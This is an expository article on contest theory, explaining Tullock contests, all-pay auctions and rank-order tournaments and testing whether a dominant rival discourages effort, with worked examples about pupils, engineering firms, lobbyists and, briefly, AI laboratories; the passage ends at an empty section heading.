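# Do dominant rivals discourage effort? Contest theory, field evidence and the race between AI laboratories

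## Contests, effort and what discouragement means

In economics, a contest is a competition in which everyone spends effort or money but only some competitors win a prize. Lawsuits are contests, since even the losing side has to pay its lawyers. So are elections, patent races, promotions inside a company, sports tournaments and wars. Corchón's *The theory of contests* traces the field to papers by Gordon Tullock in 1967 and 1980 and by Anne Krueger in 1974. These papers studied rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a privilege, such as a monopoly, rather than to make anything. Economists later applied the same model to other rivalries. Konrad's *Dynamic Contests* (2010) lists fights among animals and research races between firms among its uses.

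Economists often expect contestants to try less when they face a much stronger rival, because someone who will probably lose whatever they do has little reason to make an effort. They call this the discouragement effect. If companies behave this way, the effect matters in any industry with a clear leader. Advanced AI may be one such industry, with a handful of frontier laboratories (companies that train models at or near the highest current capability) competing to overtake one another. It is still unclear when a dominant rival reduces effort, by how much, and whether firms respond as golfers or participants in experiments do.

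### The parts of a contest

Suppose two pupils, Ruth and Tom, compete for one prize, a scholarship worth 1,000 dollars. Each decides how much to give up to prepare, such as free evenings, wages from a weekend job or the price of a tutor. This sacrifice is the pupil's effort, counted in dollars for convenience, and neither pupil gets it back. Output is what the preparation produces, in this case how well the pupil knows the material. If Ruth learns faster than Tom, she gets more output from the same evening of study, and we call her the abler contestant.

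The contest success function is the rule that turns the two pupils' outputs into each pupil's chance of winning. A careful examiner and a distracted one would give the same two pupils different chances, so each examiner corresponds to a different contest success function.

Economists usually predict how much each pupil will prepare by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody would gain by changing their own choice alone. Suppose Ruth and Tom are equally able and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If both spend 250 dollars, each has an even chance at 1,000 dollars and gains 250 on average. If Ruth spends 300 while Tom stays at 250, her chance rises to about 55 percent, but her average gain falls to about 245. If she spends 200, her average gain falls to about 244. She has no reason to change her spending, and the same is true of Tom,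 so spending 250 each is an equilibrium.

Tom and Ruth would both do better than in equilibrium if they could sign an agreement to spend 50 each, which would give each an even chance and an average gain of 450. But if Tom spends 50, Ruth can spend 150, win three times in four and gain 600 on average, so the agreement would not hold without someone to enforce it. The calculation assumes that both pupils care only about their average winnings in money, but real contestants may care about other things too.

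### Three standard contests

*A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) organises the experimental literature around three models, which differ mainly in how much luck can affect the outcome.

The Tullock contest takes its name from the economist who introduced it in 1980 to study rent-seeking. A contestant's chance of winning is their own output, raised to a power *r*, divided by the sum of everyone's output raised to the same power:

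$$p_i = \frac{y_i^{\,r}}{y_1^{\,r} + y_2^{\,r} + \dots + y_n^{\,r}}$$

Here *y* is output and *n* is the number of contestants. The power *r* measures decisiveness, or how strongly a lead in output raises the chance of winning. When *r* is 0, effort makes no difference. When *r* is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of output is a ticket, so a contestant with twice the output of a single rival wins two times in three. When *r* is 2, the same contestant wins four times in five. The formula also assumes that if one contestant leaves, the relative chances of the others stay the same. Corchón finds this debatable and gives the example of a three-team sports league in which two teams win the league equally often, but one of those two always wins when the third team is absent. Still, other economists have derived the formula from models of innovation tournaments and patent races,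 which gives some reason to think it describes research as well as lobbying.

In an all-pay auction, everyone pays and the highest output always wins, as if the examiner never made a mistake. Konrad credits the modern treatment to Hillman and Riley in 1989 and to Baye, Kovenock and de Vries in 1996, though special cases go back to the 1970s. This contest has no stable pair of fixed efforts. If Ruth knew that Tom would spend 300 dollars, she would spend 301. Tom would then prefer 302, and they would keep raising their spending until the scholarship was no longer worth the price. One of them would then do better to spend nothing, and the other could win with a single dollar. In equilibrium, each picks an effort at random from a range, so the rival cannot predict it and spend slightly more. When the two are equally able, their total spending on average equals the value of the prize, and neither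 expects to gain by taking part.

The rank-order tournament comes from labour economics. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although nobody's skill triples in a day. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that motivates the people still competing for it. In their model, each worker chooses how much to invest in skill, and the employer sees only the combined effect of skill and luck. The better performer gets the larger of two prizes fixed beforehand, however narrow the margin. Workers invest more when the gap between the prizes is larger and when a little extra skill is more likely to change the result. Luck has to be fairly important, because with too little of it the model may have no settled equilibrium, like the all-pay auction.

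The workers in Lazear and Rosen's basic model are identical, and none knows who the opponent will be, so a strong rival can't discourage anyone. Discouragement arises once contestants differ and know it. Lazear and Rosen then consider workers of unequal ability and find that, when an employer knows each worker's ability in advance, suitable handicaps let all of them compete efficiently in the same firm.

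### Three claims with one name

Economists use "discouragement effect" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

*Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) summarises the usual argument for why a stronger rival discourages effort in a contest between two. The weaker contestant cuts back because the chance of winning is small. The stronger one expects this and cuts back too, since an easy win takes less effort. When one dominant participant faces a whole field, this is called the superstar effect.

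This argument is less secure than its popularity suggests. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, examined the widely used models of one-round contests and concluded that the effect "has no robust theoretical foundation" in them. In one large class of models, differences in ability can raise total effort as well as lower it, though a stronger rival could still reduce the weaker contestant's effort without reducing the total. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, trace part of the problem to the standard raffle-type contest, where a leader's extra effort always makes the trailing player's next unit of effort less effective. This follows from the modeller's choice of contest success function, and other functions allow the opposite.

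So the claim has to be tested with data. The best-known data come from golf tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, and experimenters have also paired unequal contestants in the laboratory. Attacks on leaders and alliances against them are possible counterexamples to the claim, because the weaker contestants respond to a dominant rival by spending effort to bring it down.

**Rivals are more numerous.** In this case, the contestants may all be equally able. Corchón shows that in a broad family of contests, each contestant's effort falls as the number of contestants grows. If three more pupils as able as Ruth and Tom entered the raffle-type scholarship contest, each pupil would spend 160 dollars instead of 250, but total spending would rise from 500 to 800. An organiser who wanted as much total studying as possible would therefore welcome the newcomers, even though each pupil would study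 less.

The same claim takes a different form when effort means searching for a good result, such as a design or a prototype. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models a contest in which each attempt costs a fixed amount and produces something of random quality. Contestants keep trying until they have an attempt good enough to submit, and the best submission wins. If an attempt costs 10 dollars and the prize is 1,000 dollars, two contestants will each keep trying until they get a result in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 tries on average. With five contestants, each stops at a result in the top 5 percent, which takes about 20 tries. In both cases, combined spending equals the prize on average.

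But this holds when contestants can try as often as they like. If the number of attempts is limited and each attempt is cheap, an extra rival makes contestants hold out for a better result before they stop trying, and lowers that standard only once the field is large. An influential 1995 paper by Taylor had claimed that more rivals always lower the standard; Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace that claim to a term missing from the derivation. Online programming contests provide most of the field evidence, because the number of entrants varies between contests. They also offer evidence on the effect of stronger rivals, since able and less able programmers may respond differently to a bigger field.

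**One has fallen behind.** Contestants who start out equal can still become discouraged once one of them wins the first round. Suppose that Ruth and Tom sit up to three exams, and the first to win two gets a scholarship. Ruth wins the first. If each exam works like an all-pay auction, Tom should now give up, for a reason Konrad sets out. Winning the second exam would only bring him level, and that is worth nothing to him because the effort spent in a level all-pay auction uses up the whole value of the prize. If each exam works like a raffle, he should keep trying, but he has less at stake than Ruth. Being level is worth 250 dollars to each pupil, as computed above, so Tom would gain 250 by winning the second exam. Ruth would get 1,000 by winning it and be left with 250 by losing, so she has 750 at stake.

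Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, find that this kind of discouragement goes away if the rules let the lead change hands easily. When a player has to win many rounds in a row, one loss wipes out everything the leader has built, and total effort comes close to the full value of the prize. Making the contest longer is not enough. In a tug-of-war, where a player has to get a certain number of wins ahead, a long enough lead discourages the laggard almost completely, even if the finish is still far off. Deng, Fu and colleagues suggest that competition over emerging technologies can resemble the contest that requires consecutive wins, because conditions keep changing.

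In the laboratory, a lead seems to have a weaker effect than theory predicts. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests (2025)*, which combines a model with an experiment, reports that larger head starts were associated with lower bids in the next stage, but only when the head start was not small. The drop in bids was also smaller than the equilibrium calculation implied. The field evidence on falling behind comes from best-of-three tennis matches and from drug developers who learn that a rival's project has succeeded or failed.

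All of this can happen at once when a strong new company enters an industry. The existing companies have one more rival, that rival is stronger than the last, and some of them may suddenly be behind. If they then cut their spending, the cut alone won't show which change caused it.

### Effort and observed performance

All three claims are about effort, which hardly anyone observes outside laboratory experiments. The employer in Lazear and Rosen's model sees what a worker produced but cannot tell investment from luck. Researchers with field data have the same problem, because golf records contain scores, programming platforms record submissions, and drug databases list projects that companies abandoned.

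Each of these can change while effort stays the same. A golfer who needs more strokes when a superstar is playing may be trying less, but may also be nervous or taking risky shots to catch up. The superstar may also prefer tournaments on harder courses, which would worsen everyone's scores even if nobody tried less. A programmer who submits once instead of five times may have spent longer on the one entry. A company that drops a drug project after a rival's similar drug fails has probably learned something about the chemistry, which is a good reason to stop and has little to do with morale or the odds of winning a race.

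Professional darts removes some of these difficulties. The board is always the same, opponents can't interfere with a throw, and the draw pairs many weaker players with stronger ones at random. Brox and Goller analysed 4,776 matches from about 150 tournaments between 2010 and 2020. Underdogs scored worse the stronger their opponent was, even when the gap in ability was moderate, which fits the discouragement effect. But favourites scored somewhat better against much weaker opponents, whereas the standard argument predicts that they ease off. Brox and Goller think this could be because favourites choke under the pressure of a close match, or because they dread the regret of losing to someone far below them. Choking is not a change in effort, and if pressure can spoil a favourite's throw, it is hard to rule out that something similar spoils the underdog's. The underdogs' lower scores may therefore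 not mean that they tried less.

Experimenters can record effort directly by having subjects buy it. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, did so in raffle-type contests. Compared with an even match, subjects invested less against a stronger opponent and the same amount against a weaker one. This is much cleaner evidence about effort than a golf score, but the decision subjects faced is much further from anything a company does.

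For firms, spending is closer to effort than a score is, but the prize is harder to define. Ruth and Tom compete for one scholarship, and second place is worth nothing. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI laboratories tuning their model architectures as a case similar to, but not quite the same as, their search contest, because each firm's earnings depend on how good its own result is, and more than one firm can profit. If the laboratory with the second-best model still finds customers, it has a reason to keep spending that Tom doesn't have.

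## Five unequal rivals and one prize

Suppose that second place is worth nothing. Five engineering firms compete for one government contract worth 100 million dollars, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total design work. This is the Tullock contest with *r* equal to 1, the same raffle that Ruth and Tom entered for their scholarship. A unit of design work costs an ordinary firm 1 million dollars. A more capable firm pays less per unit, and for now this is the only difference between firms. Every firm knows the others' costs.

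If all the firms are ordinary, their equilibrium spending depends only on how many there are. Dollar amounts from here on are in millions.

| Number of equal firms | Each firm spends | All firms together spend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 80.0 |
| 6 | 13.9 | 83.3 |

As in the scholarship contest, each newcomer makes the others cut back but raises the total, which gradually approaches 100, the full value of the contract.

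Now let one of the five firms find a cheaper way to do design work, while the other four stay as they were.

| Leader's cost per unit | Leader's chance | Leader spends | Each follower spends | Total spending | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 16.0 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| 0.50 | 56% | 24.7 | 9.9 | 64.2 | 88.9 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 18.0 | 5.5 | 40.1 | 94.1 |

When the leader's cost halves, the followers cut their spending by more than a third, although their own skills and the value of the contract haven't changed. When it halves again, they spend about a third of the original amount. This is the superstar effect. The leader's own spending first rises by half, then falls most of the way back. Total output rises each time, because a firm that pays 0.25 per unit gets four units of work for each million it spends. After the second halving, the government receives more design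 work than it did at the start, although the industry spends half as much.

### Why spending peaks at an even chance

Each firm produces output *y* at a cost of *c* per unit, and *Y* is the total output of all firms. A firm's chance of winning the prize *V* is *p* = *y*/*Y*, so its average gain is *Vp* − *cy*.

One more unit of output gives the firm another ticket in the raffle, but it also makes the raffle bigger, which devalues the tickets that the firm already holds. The net effect is to raise the firm's chance by (1 − *p*)/*Y*. The firm goes on producing until that extra chance is worth exactly what the unit costs:

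$$\frac{V(1-p_i)}{Y} = c_i \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i = 1 - \frac{c_i\,Y}{V}$$

The chances of all the active firms have to add up to 1. If there are *m* of them, adding up the right-hand equation gives total output:

$$Y = \frac{(m-1)\,V}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}$$

A firm's spending is its cost times its output, or *c* × *p* × *Y*. The first equation shows that *cY* equals *V*(1 − *p*), so

$$\text{spending}_i = V\,p_i\,(1-p_i)$$

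We can check this against the table using the leader with a cost of 0.5. The five costs add up to 4.5, so total output is 400/4.5, or 88.9. The leader's chance of winning is 1 − 0.444, or 56 percent, and its spending is 100 × 0.556 × 0.444, or 24.7.

A firm's spending in equilibrium therefore depends only on its chance of winning and the size of the prize. A firm with a 10 percent chance spends 9, and so does a firm with a 90 percent chance. Spending peaks at 25, a quarter of the prize, when a firm's chance is one half. Firms with a low chance spend little because tickets cost them too much to be worth buying in quantity, while firms with a high chance already hold most of the tickets, so each new one competes mostly with their own.

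When one firm's cost falls, total output rises and every other firm's chance of winning falls. A firm spends most when its chance is one half, so any rival already below that level spends less. Only one firm can have a chance above one half, so at most one rival can respond by spending more. If the leader again has a cost of 0.5 and one of its four followers improves so that its cost falls from 1 to 0.8, the leader's chance falls from 56 to 53 percent and its spending rises slightly, from 24.7 to 24.9. Spending by each of the other three followers falls from 9.9 to 6.5.

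With only two firms, one firm's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both and they always spend equal amounts. A star with a cost of 0.5 and an ordinary firm would each spend 22.2, compared with 25 in an even match. Both firms cut back, exactly as the textbook story predicts. That prediction often fails in a larger field, as it did when the leader's spending rose from 16 to 24.7.

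The general version of this contest comes from Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, which allows any number of contestants who differ in ability or in how much they value the prize. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, used Stein's model as the background to a study of golfers and skiers, and printed a condition for a contestant's effort to fall when a rival becomes abler:

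$$\theta_i \le \frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\Gamma$$

Here θ is ability, *n* is the number of contestants and Γ is the harmonic mean of all their abilities (an average that gives more weight to small values). In this model, ability is output per dollar, or 1/*c*. Substituting this turns the condition into *cY*/*V* ≥ 1/2, where *cY*/*V* is the contestant's chance of losing. So the formula is correct and gives the same rule as before, that effort falls if a contestant's own chance of winning is below one half.

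Babington and colleagues' verbal explanation is less reliable. With two players, the condition requires a player's ability to be below the harmonic mean of the two abilities. That mean lies between them, so the condition holds only for the weaker player, not always, as they write. The stronger player tries harder when the opponent improves. With more than two players, whether effort falls depends on the contestant's own chance of winning, which a bigger field lowers, and not on the superstar being sufficiently able, as they also write. Three equal firms each have a one-third chance, so they are already on the side of the peak where any improvement by a rival, however small, makes them cut back. A star does reduce a weaker opponent's effort in this contest, as people usually conclude from the model, but the star's lead doesn't have to reach a minimum size.

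### Telling a newcomer from a star

A strong new company makes the field both larger and less equal, and the model lets us separate the two effects. Four ordinary firms spend 18.8 each. If a fifth ordinary firm arrives, each of the first four cuts its spending to 16. If the fifth firm is instead a star with a cost of 0.5, each of them cuts its spending to 9.9. A little under a third of that total fall of 8.9 comes from having one more rival, and the rest comes from that rival's strength.

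Making this split in a real industry takes an idea of what an ordinary newcomer would have done, and that is seldom available.

Adding rivals can also lead a contestant to spend more. When a star with a cost of 0.5 faces one ordinary firm, then two, three and four, each ordinary firm's spending falls from 22.2 to 16, 12.2 and 9.9. The star's spending rises from 22.2 to 24, 24.5 and 24.7, because each newcomer brings its chance of winning closer to one half. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) proves the general result for contestants who value the prize differently. An additional player lowers each existing player's chance of winning and raises total spending, but may raise or lower an individual's spending.

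One further consequence of the formula is useful with a large field. Adding up *Vp*(1 − *p*) over all the firms gives

$$\text{total spending} = V\left(1 - p_1^2 - p_2^2 - \dots - p_m^2\right)$$

The sum of the squared chances of winning is a Herfindahl index, which competition authorities calculate from market shares to measure how concentrated a market is. Total spending is highest when the chances are equal and falls as they become more concentrated. So for a fixed number of active firms, the Tullock contest with *r* equal to 1 supports the common wisdom that inequality reduces total spending, though this may not hold in other contests.

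### When a firm gives up

The four followers in the example kept competing however low the leader's cost fell, partly because they were identical. Another example has five firms with costs of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5.

For a firm that has produced nothing so far, a first unit of output adds about 1/*Y* to its chance of winning and is worth *V*/*Y*, since the firm has no earlier units that could lose value. If the unit costs more than that, the firm does best to stay out. *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020), a survey of research on unequal contests, sets out an equivalent rule. Firms are added one at a time, from lowest cost to highest, with total output recalculated after each, until the next firm's cost is too high. The two lowest-cost firms always compete, because a firm with no rival would produce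 so little that the second would gain by entering.

When the three cheapest firms compete, total output is 200/2.3, or about 87, and a first unit of output would be worth 1.15 to another firm. That unit would cost the fourth firm 1.2, so it narrowly stays out. The fifth firm's cost is well above 1.15. The left half of the table shows the equilibrium when all five firms can take part, and the right half shows what happens if the government disqualifies the cheapest.

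| Cost per unit | Chance, all five allowed | Spending | Chance, leader disqualified | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 24.6 | – | – |
| 0.8 | 30% | 21.2 | 47% | 24.9 |
| 1.0 | 13% | 11.3 | 33% | 22.2 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 16.0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total spending | | 57.1 | | 63.1 |
| Total output | | 87.0 | | 66.7 |

Without the leader, the firm with a cost of 1.0 almost doubles its spending, and the firm with a cost of 1.2 enters. The value of a first unit rises to exactly 1.5, which equals the last firm's cost, so that firm would enter if the value were any higher.

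Firms in this model drop out because of all their rivals, not only the leader. The fourth firm could beat the threshold if either of the two middle firms were somewhat weaker. This also explains why the four identical followers all stayed. If they had left, the leader would have had little reason to produce much, and coming back would have taken little effort.

Real contests usually also have an entry price, such as the price of a laboratory or licence that a firm needs before it can produce anything. In the Tullock contest with *r* equal to 1, a firm's average gain after its spending is *Vp*². Each of five equal firms gains 4 on average. Once one of them has a cost of 0.5, the other four gain only 1.2 each. With an entry price of 2, all five equal firms would take part, but the star's arrival would drive one follower out. The remaining three would then gain 2.04 each, just enough to stay.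 A modest entry price is therefore enough for a star to cause dropout, even among identical followers.

The two kinds of response look very different from outside. The firm with a cost of 1.0 halves its budget when the leader is present, which an observer without its accounts might not notice. The firm with a cost of 1.2 drops out, although its ability is only a little lower. In this example, the followers cut their spending by 30.6 in total, of which 14.6 came from the two that stayed and 16 from those that left. Counting only the firms that left would therefore miss nearly half of the leader's effect on the followers' spending, and studying only the survivors would miss the rest.

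### Excluding the strongest contestant

Disqualifying the leader raised total spending from 57 to 63. This resembles a well-known result about lobbying, but the resemblance is partly misleading.

*Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) treats lobbying for a political favour as an all-pay auction. The politician can't openly sell the favour, so lobbyists make campaign contributions. The largest contributor gets the favour, and the losers don't get their money back. Baye and colleagues found that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible may do best to shut out some lobbyists, particularly those who want the favour most. Economists call this the exclusion principle.

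*Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) briefly explains the mechanism. Suppose three lobbyists bid for a politician's favour, which is worth 200 thousand dollars to Ada, 100 to Ben and 90 to Carla. Ben would never bid more than 100, so Ada doesn't need to either. In equilibrium she picks a bid at random between 0 and 100, averaging 50. Ben bids nothing half of the time and otherwise picks from the same range, so his average is 25. Carla bids nothing. The politician collects 75 on average.

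If the politician shuts Ada out, Ben and Carla both have to bid seriously because they are nearly equal. On average, Ben bids 45 and Carla 40.5, so the politician collects 85.5. Ada's presence cost the politician money because her advantage made Ben bid timidly, which let her win cheaply.

In a raffle, excluding the strongest contestant does not raise total spending. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, worked out the equilibrium for any number of lobbyists with different valuations and showed that the exclusion principle does not apply. When Ada, Ben and Carla all buy tickets, they spend 76.6 in total, of which Ada spends 47.3. Without her, Ben and Carla each spend more than before, but their total is only 47.4.

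In the raffle, each contestant's chance of winning falls as total output rises, and the chances must add up to 1. If a contestant with a positive chance is excluded, the others' chances must therefore rise, which can happen only if total output falls. This argument holds for any number of contestants, even if the exclusion draws in some who had stayed out.

Fang's result applies to the engineering firms' total output, which fell from 87 to 67 when the leader left, but not to their total spending, which rose. It applies to output because a firm with a cost of 0.5 per unit produces exactly as much as a firm that pays 1 per unit and values the contract at 200. Ada, Ben and Carla value the favour differently, but a dollar buys each of them the same number of tickets, so their total spending equals their total output. The firms value the contract equally but pay different prices for their tickets,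 so their two totals differ. When Chowdhury and colleagues compare contestants with different valuations, their "total effort" corresponds to the firms' total output.

Whether the government gains by disqualifying the best firm therefore depends on what it wants. If it wants design work, it should keep that firm. If it wants the industry to invest more, perhaps because the investment trains engineers who will be useful later, it might be tempted to disqualify it, but it would then pay a higher price for the same units of work.

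Even in the all-pay auction, the politician can collect more by handicapping the strongest bidder than by excluding her. Gale and Stegeman point out that the exclusion principle depends on the politician having to give the favour to the highest bidder. Suppose instead that Ada wins only if she beats every other bid by a margin announced beforehand. She adds the margin to all her bids, and the others behave as they did before. With a margin just under 100, the politician collects nearly 175 from the same three people. Under such a rule, excluding the strongest bidder never raises revenue, though excluding someone weaker may.

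The principle has also done poorly in the laboratory. In *Exclusion in the All-Pay Auction*, Fehr and Schmid ran auctions in which excluding the most able bidder should in theory have benefited the organiser, and found that it was not profitable. They attribute this to the strongest bidders, who were willing to sacrifice a substantial part of their advantage instead of easing off. If strong contestants generally do the same, the organiser has less to gain by excluding them.

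### Does inequality always reduce effort?

The two-firm contest fits the usual story well, but Drugov and Ryvkin think it is nearly unique in doing so. Among the common two-player models they survey, the raffle and a close variant are the only ones in which both players reduce their effort whenever they become less equal. They call this a knife-edge case.

They attribute much of the confusion to comparing contests that differ in more than inequality. They ask what happens if both players become better by the same amount. In some models, effort stays the same, so only the players' relative ability matters. In others, effort changes even though the players are as equal as before. The engineering contest belongs to the first group if effort is measured by spending and to the second if it is measured by output. If two equal firms both halve their costs, each still spends 25, but their combined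 output doubles from 50 to 100.

For two firms, total output is *V* divided by the sum of their costs. With costs of 1 and 1, output is 50. If one firm's cost falls to 0.5 and the other's rises to 1.5, output stays at 50, but if the other's rises only to 1.25, output rises to 57. If one firm gets 1.5 units per million and the other 0.5, rather than 1 each, their costs become 0.67 and 2, and output drops to 37.5. In all three cases the firms become less equal and spend less in total, but output stays level, rises or falls depending on how their abilities are spread apart. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that in models of this kind, for the usual averages, there is always one way of making the players less equal that raises total output and another that lowers it.

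They also give an example in which effort itself rises, a rank-order tournament between two players. Luck is spread evenly over a range, so a little more output always raises the chance of winning by the same amount, whoever is ahead. Each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. One player's superior ability makes their own effort more productive and the opponent's less productive. In equilibrium, the stronger player's effort is multiplied by the ratio of their abilities, and the weaker player's is divided by it. With a ratio of 1.25, the stronger player's effort rises by 25 percent and the weaker player's falls by 20 percent, so total effort rises by 2.5 percent.

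Drugov and Ryvkin's example assumes that both players take part, but with luck confined to the narrow range they chose, the weaker player would lose on average and do better to make no effort. Doubling the range of luck fixes this, because both players are then better off competing, and the percentages stay the same. Even so, a gain of 2.5 percent is a small encouragement effect, and the weaker player still tries less. The example undermines the claim about total effort and the claim that favourites relax, but it does not support the view that the underdog will fight harder.

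The assumed cost of effort also matters. Ryvkin's 2013 paper studied raffle-type contests in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. Chowdhury and colleagues report its finding that differences between players raise total effort if those costs rise gently and reduce it if they rise steeply.

The engineering contest's assumptions also determine who tries harder. A firm with lower costs never spends less than a firm with higher costs, although with two firms they spend the same. In *Player strength and effort in contests*, Giebe and Gürtler (2024) suspected that this kind of result came from modelling stronger players as those who find effort easier or have a greater desire to win. In their tournament, effort is equally hard for everyone, and a stronger player tends to perform better at any level of effort. They found that with three or more players, who tries harder depends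 on the prizes. Stronger players try harder if only the best performer gets anything, but less hard if everyone except the worst performer gets the same reward.

Extra effort matters only when it changes which prize a player gets. Strong players are often close to first place and seldom close to last. When the only thing to avoid is coming last, they are already fairly safe, and weak players have more reason to try. With two players, coming first is the same as not coming last, and both choose the same effort. If there are several identical prizes, players of middling strength may try hardest. These results compare players' effort within one contest. They don't show how weaker players would respond if the strongest became even stronger, so they do more to complicate the idea that favourites relax than to test the superstar effect.

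An advantage can also be work already done. Suppose the five engineering firms all have a cost of 1, but one has 10 units of usable design work left over from an earlier project. Without that work, each firm would produce 16 units. The firm with the head start now produces only 6 more, which saves it 10 million dollars. The other four are not discouraged and still produce 16 each, so every firm still has a 20 percent chance of winning. Drugov and Ryvkin include a two-player version of this contest among their examples, and Chowdhury and colleagues describe such a head start as a perfect substitute for effort in the raffle.

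This changes once the head start is larger than what the firm would have produced anyway. With a head start of 40 units, the leader spends nothing and has a 46 percent chance of winning, so someone who saw only its current budget would think it had dropped out. The followers cut their spending from 16 to 11.6 each, a smaller cut than when they faced a firm with half their costs, which brought them down to 9.9.

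## How strongly effort decides the winner

The engineering firms competed in a raffle, where *r* is 1. Their reaction to a stronger rival depends heavily on *r*. When one of the five firms halved its cost, the other four cut their spending by 38 percent, from 16 to 9.9. If *r* had been 0.5, they would have cut it by 10 percent in response to the same improvement, from 8 to 7.2.

The power *r* is approximately the percentage by which a contestant's odds of winning rise when its output rises by 1 percent. In *Punishment and Accuracy Level in Contests*, Wang (2010) treats *r* as the accuracy of whoever picks the winner, so the careful examiner in the scholarship contest has a higher *r* than the distracted one.

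### Two unequal firms

Suppose two firms compete for the contract worth 100 million dollars, and the stronger one gets *k* times as much output from each dollar. Near the equilibrium, raising output by 1 percent raises a firm's chance of winning by *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) percentage points. The firm stops where the value of that extra chance equals its cost, which gives

$$\text{spending} = r\,V\,p\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{k^{\,r}}{1+k^{\,r}}$$

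where *p* is the stronger firm's chance. As in the raffle, the two firms spend the same amount, so the stronger one ends up with *k* times the output. The spending formula also holds in a larger field if each firm uses its own chance of winning.

The table shows what each firm spends, in millions. The cuts are relative to a match between equals with the same *r*.

| *r* | Equal firms | One twice as able | Cut | One eight times as able | Cut |
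|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.1 | 3% | 9.6 | 23% |
| 0.75 | 18.8 | 17.5 | 6% | 10.8 | 43% |
| 1 | 25.0 | 22.2 | 11% | 9.9 | 60% |
| 2 or more | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50% | 6.3 | 88% |

The same twofold advantage reduces spending by 3 percent in one contest and by half in another. In the first three rows, the reduction in spending equals the square of the gap between the two firms' chances of winning. At *r* = 1, for example, a firm twice as able as its rival has a two-thirds chance of winning and the rival has a one-third chance. The gap is one third, so spending falls by one ninth.

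A higher *r* has two opposing effects on spending. It gives each unit of output more influence on the result, which encourages both firms to spend. But it also gives the stronger firm's advantage more influence, which discourages spending by making the result less uncertain. When one firm is eight times as able as the other, spending rises until *r* reaches about 0.74, then falls. Wang shows that spending always peaks where the stronger contestant wins about 82 percent of the time, and that more unequal contestants reach this point at a lower *r*. With a twofold advantage, spending is still rising when *r* becomes too high for this kind of equilibrium to exist.

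An organiser who wants effort from very unequal contestants may therefore get more of it with less accurate judging. Wang's example is table tennis, where the international federation shortened games from 21 points to 11. Shorter games gave other teams a better chance against China and perhaps more reason to train, though Wang has no data on whether they trained harder. The drawback is that the better contestant wins less often. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (2022) finds that an organiser who mainly wants the stronger player to win should set *r* at 2 or more.

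### When no fixed budget is stable

The weaker firm's average gain is *V*(1 − *p*)(1 − *rp*), where *p* is the stronger firm's chance of winning. The gain turns negative when *r* rises above 2 for equal firms, 1.38 when one firm is twice as able as the other, and 1.10 when one is eight times as able.

Beyond that limit, the weaker firm would rather stay out than lose money. But if it were certain to stay out, the stronger firm could win with very little effort, and the weaker firm would then want to compete. Wang finds an equilibrium in which the stronger firm spends a fixed amount and the weaker one competes only some of the time. When the stronger firm has a twofold advantage and *r* is 1.5, it spends 26.5. The weaker firm stays out 21 percent of the time and otherwise spends 33.3, more than its rival. Wang did not rule out other equilibria in this range.

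So a more decisive contest can make a contestant drop out, even without an entry price. But when *r* is below 1, nobody in this model drops out unless there is an entry price, because the first small amount of output raises the chance of winning very steeply. If *r* had been slightly lower, the two engineering firms that stayed out in the previous section would both have competed, though with tiny budgets.

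### The all-pay auction

When *r* is 2 or more, the Tullock contest has an equilibrium with the same average spending as the all-pay auction. Ada and Ben, the lobbyists in the previous section, bid at random in such an auction, and we can work out why they used those odds.

Suppose a strong bidder values the prize at 100 and a weak one values it at 50. The weak bidder never bids more than 50, so the strong one could bid slightly over 50 and be sure to gain almost 50. Every bid she makes must gain her the same amount on average, or she would stop making the worse ones. A bid just above zero costs her almost nothing, so it has to win half the time to gain her 50 on average. This is possible only if the weak bidder stays out half the time. A bid of 20 has to win 70 percent of the time, since an average prize of 70 minus the bid of 20 is 50. The same calculation for other bids shows that when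 the weak bidder takes part, he is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 50.

The weak bidder sometimes stays out and gains nothing, so his other bids must also gain nothing on average. For example, a bid of 20 must win 40 percent of the time, because the prize is worth 50 to him and 40 percent of 50 is 20. The strong bidder must therefore spread her bids evenly from 0 to 50. She bids 25 on average, he bids 12.5, and he wins one time in four.

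The weaker bidder would have bid 25 on average against an opponent who also valued the prize at 50, so facing the stronger rival halves his effort. In a raffle, the same change of opponent would lower his spending only from 12.5 to 11.1.

The last row of the table shows 25 for both firms because they value the prize equally and differ in cost. The weaker firm also produces 12.5 units on average, but each unit costs it twice as much.

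An all-pay auction still draws more total spending than a raffle until one of the two contestants is about 2.4 times as able as the other, or values the prize about 2.4 times as much. Beyond that ratio, the raffle draws more.

### Ratios and differences

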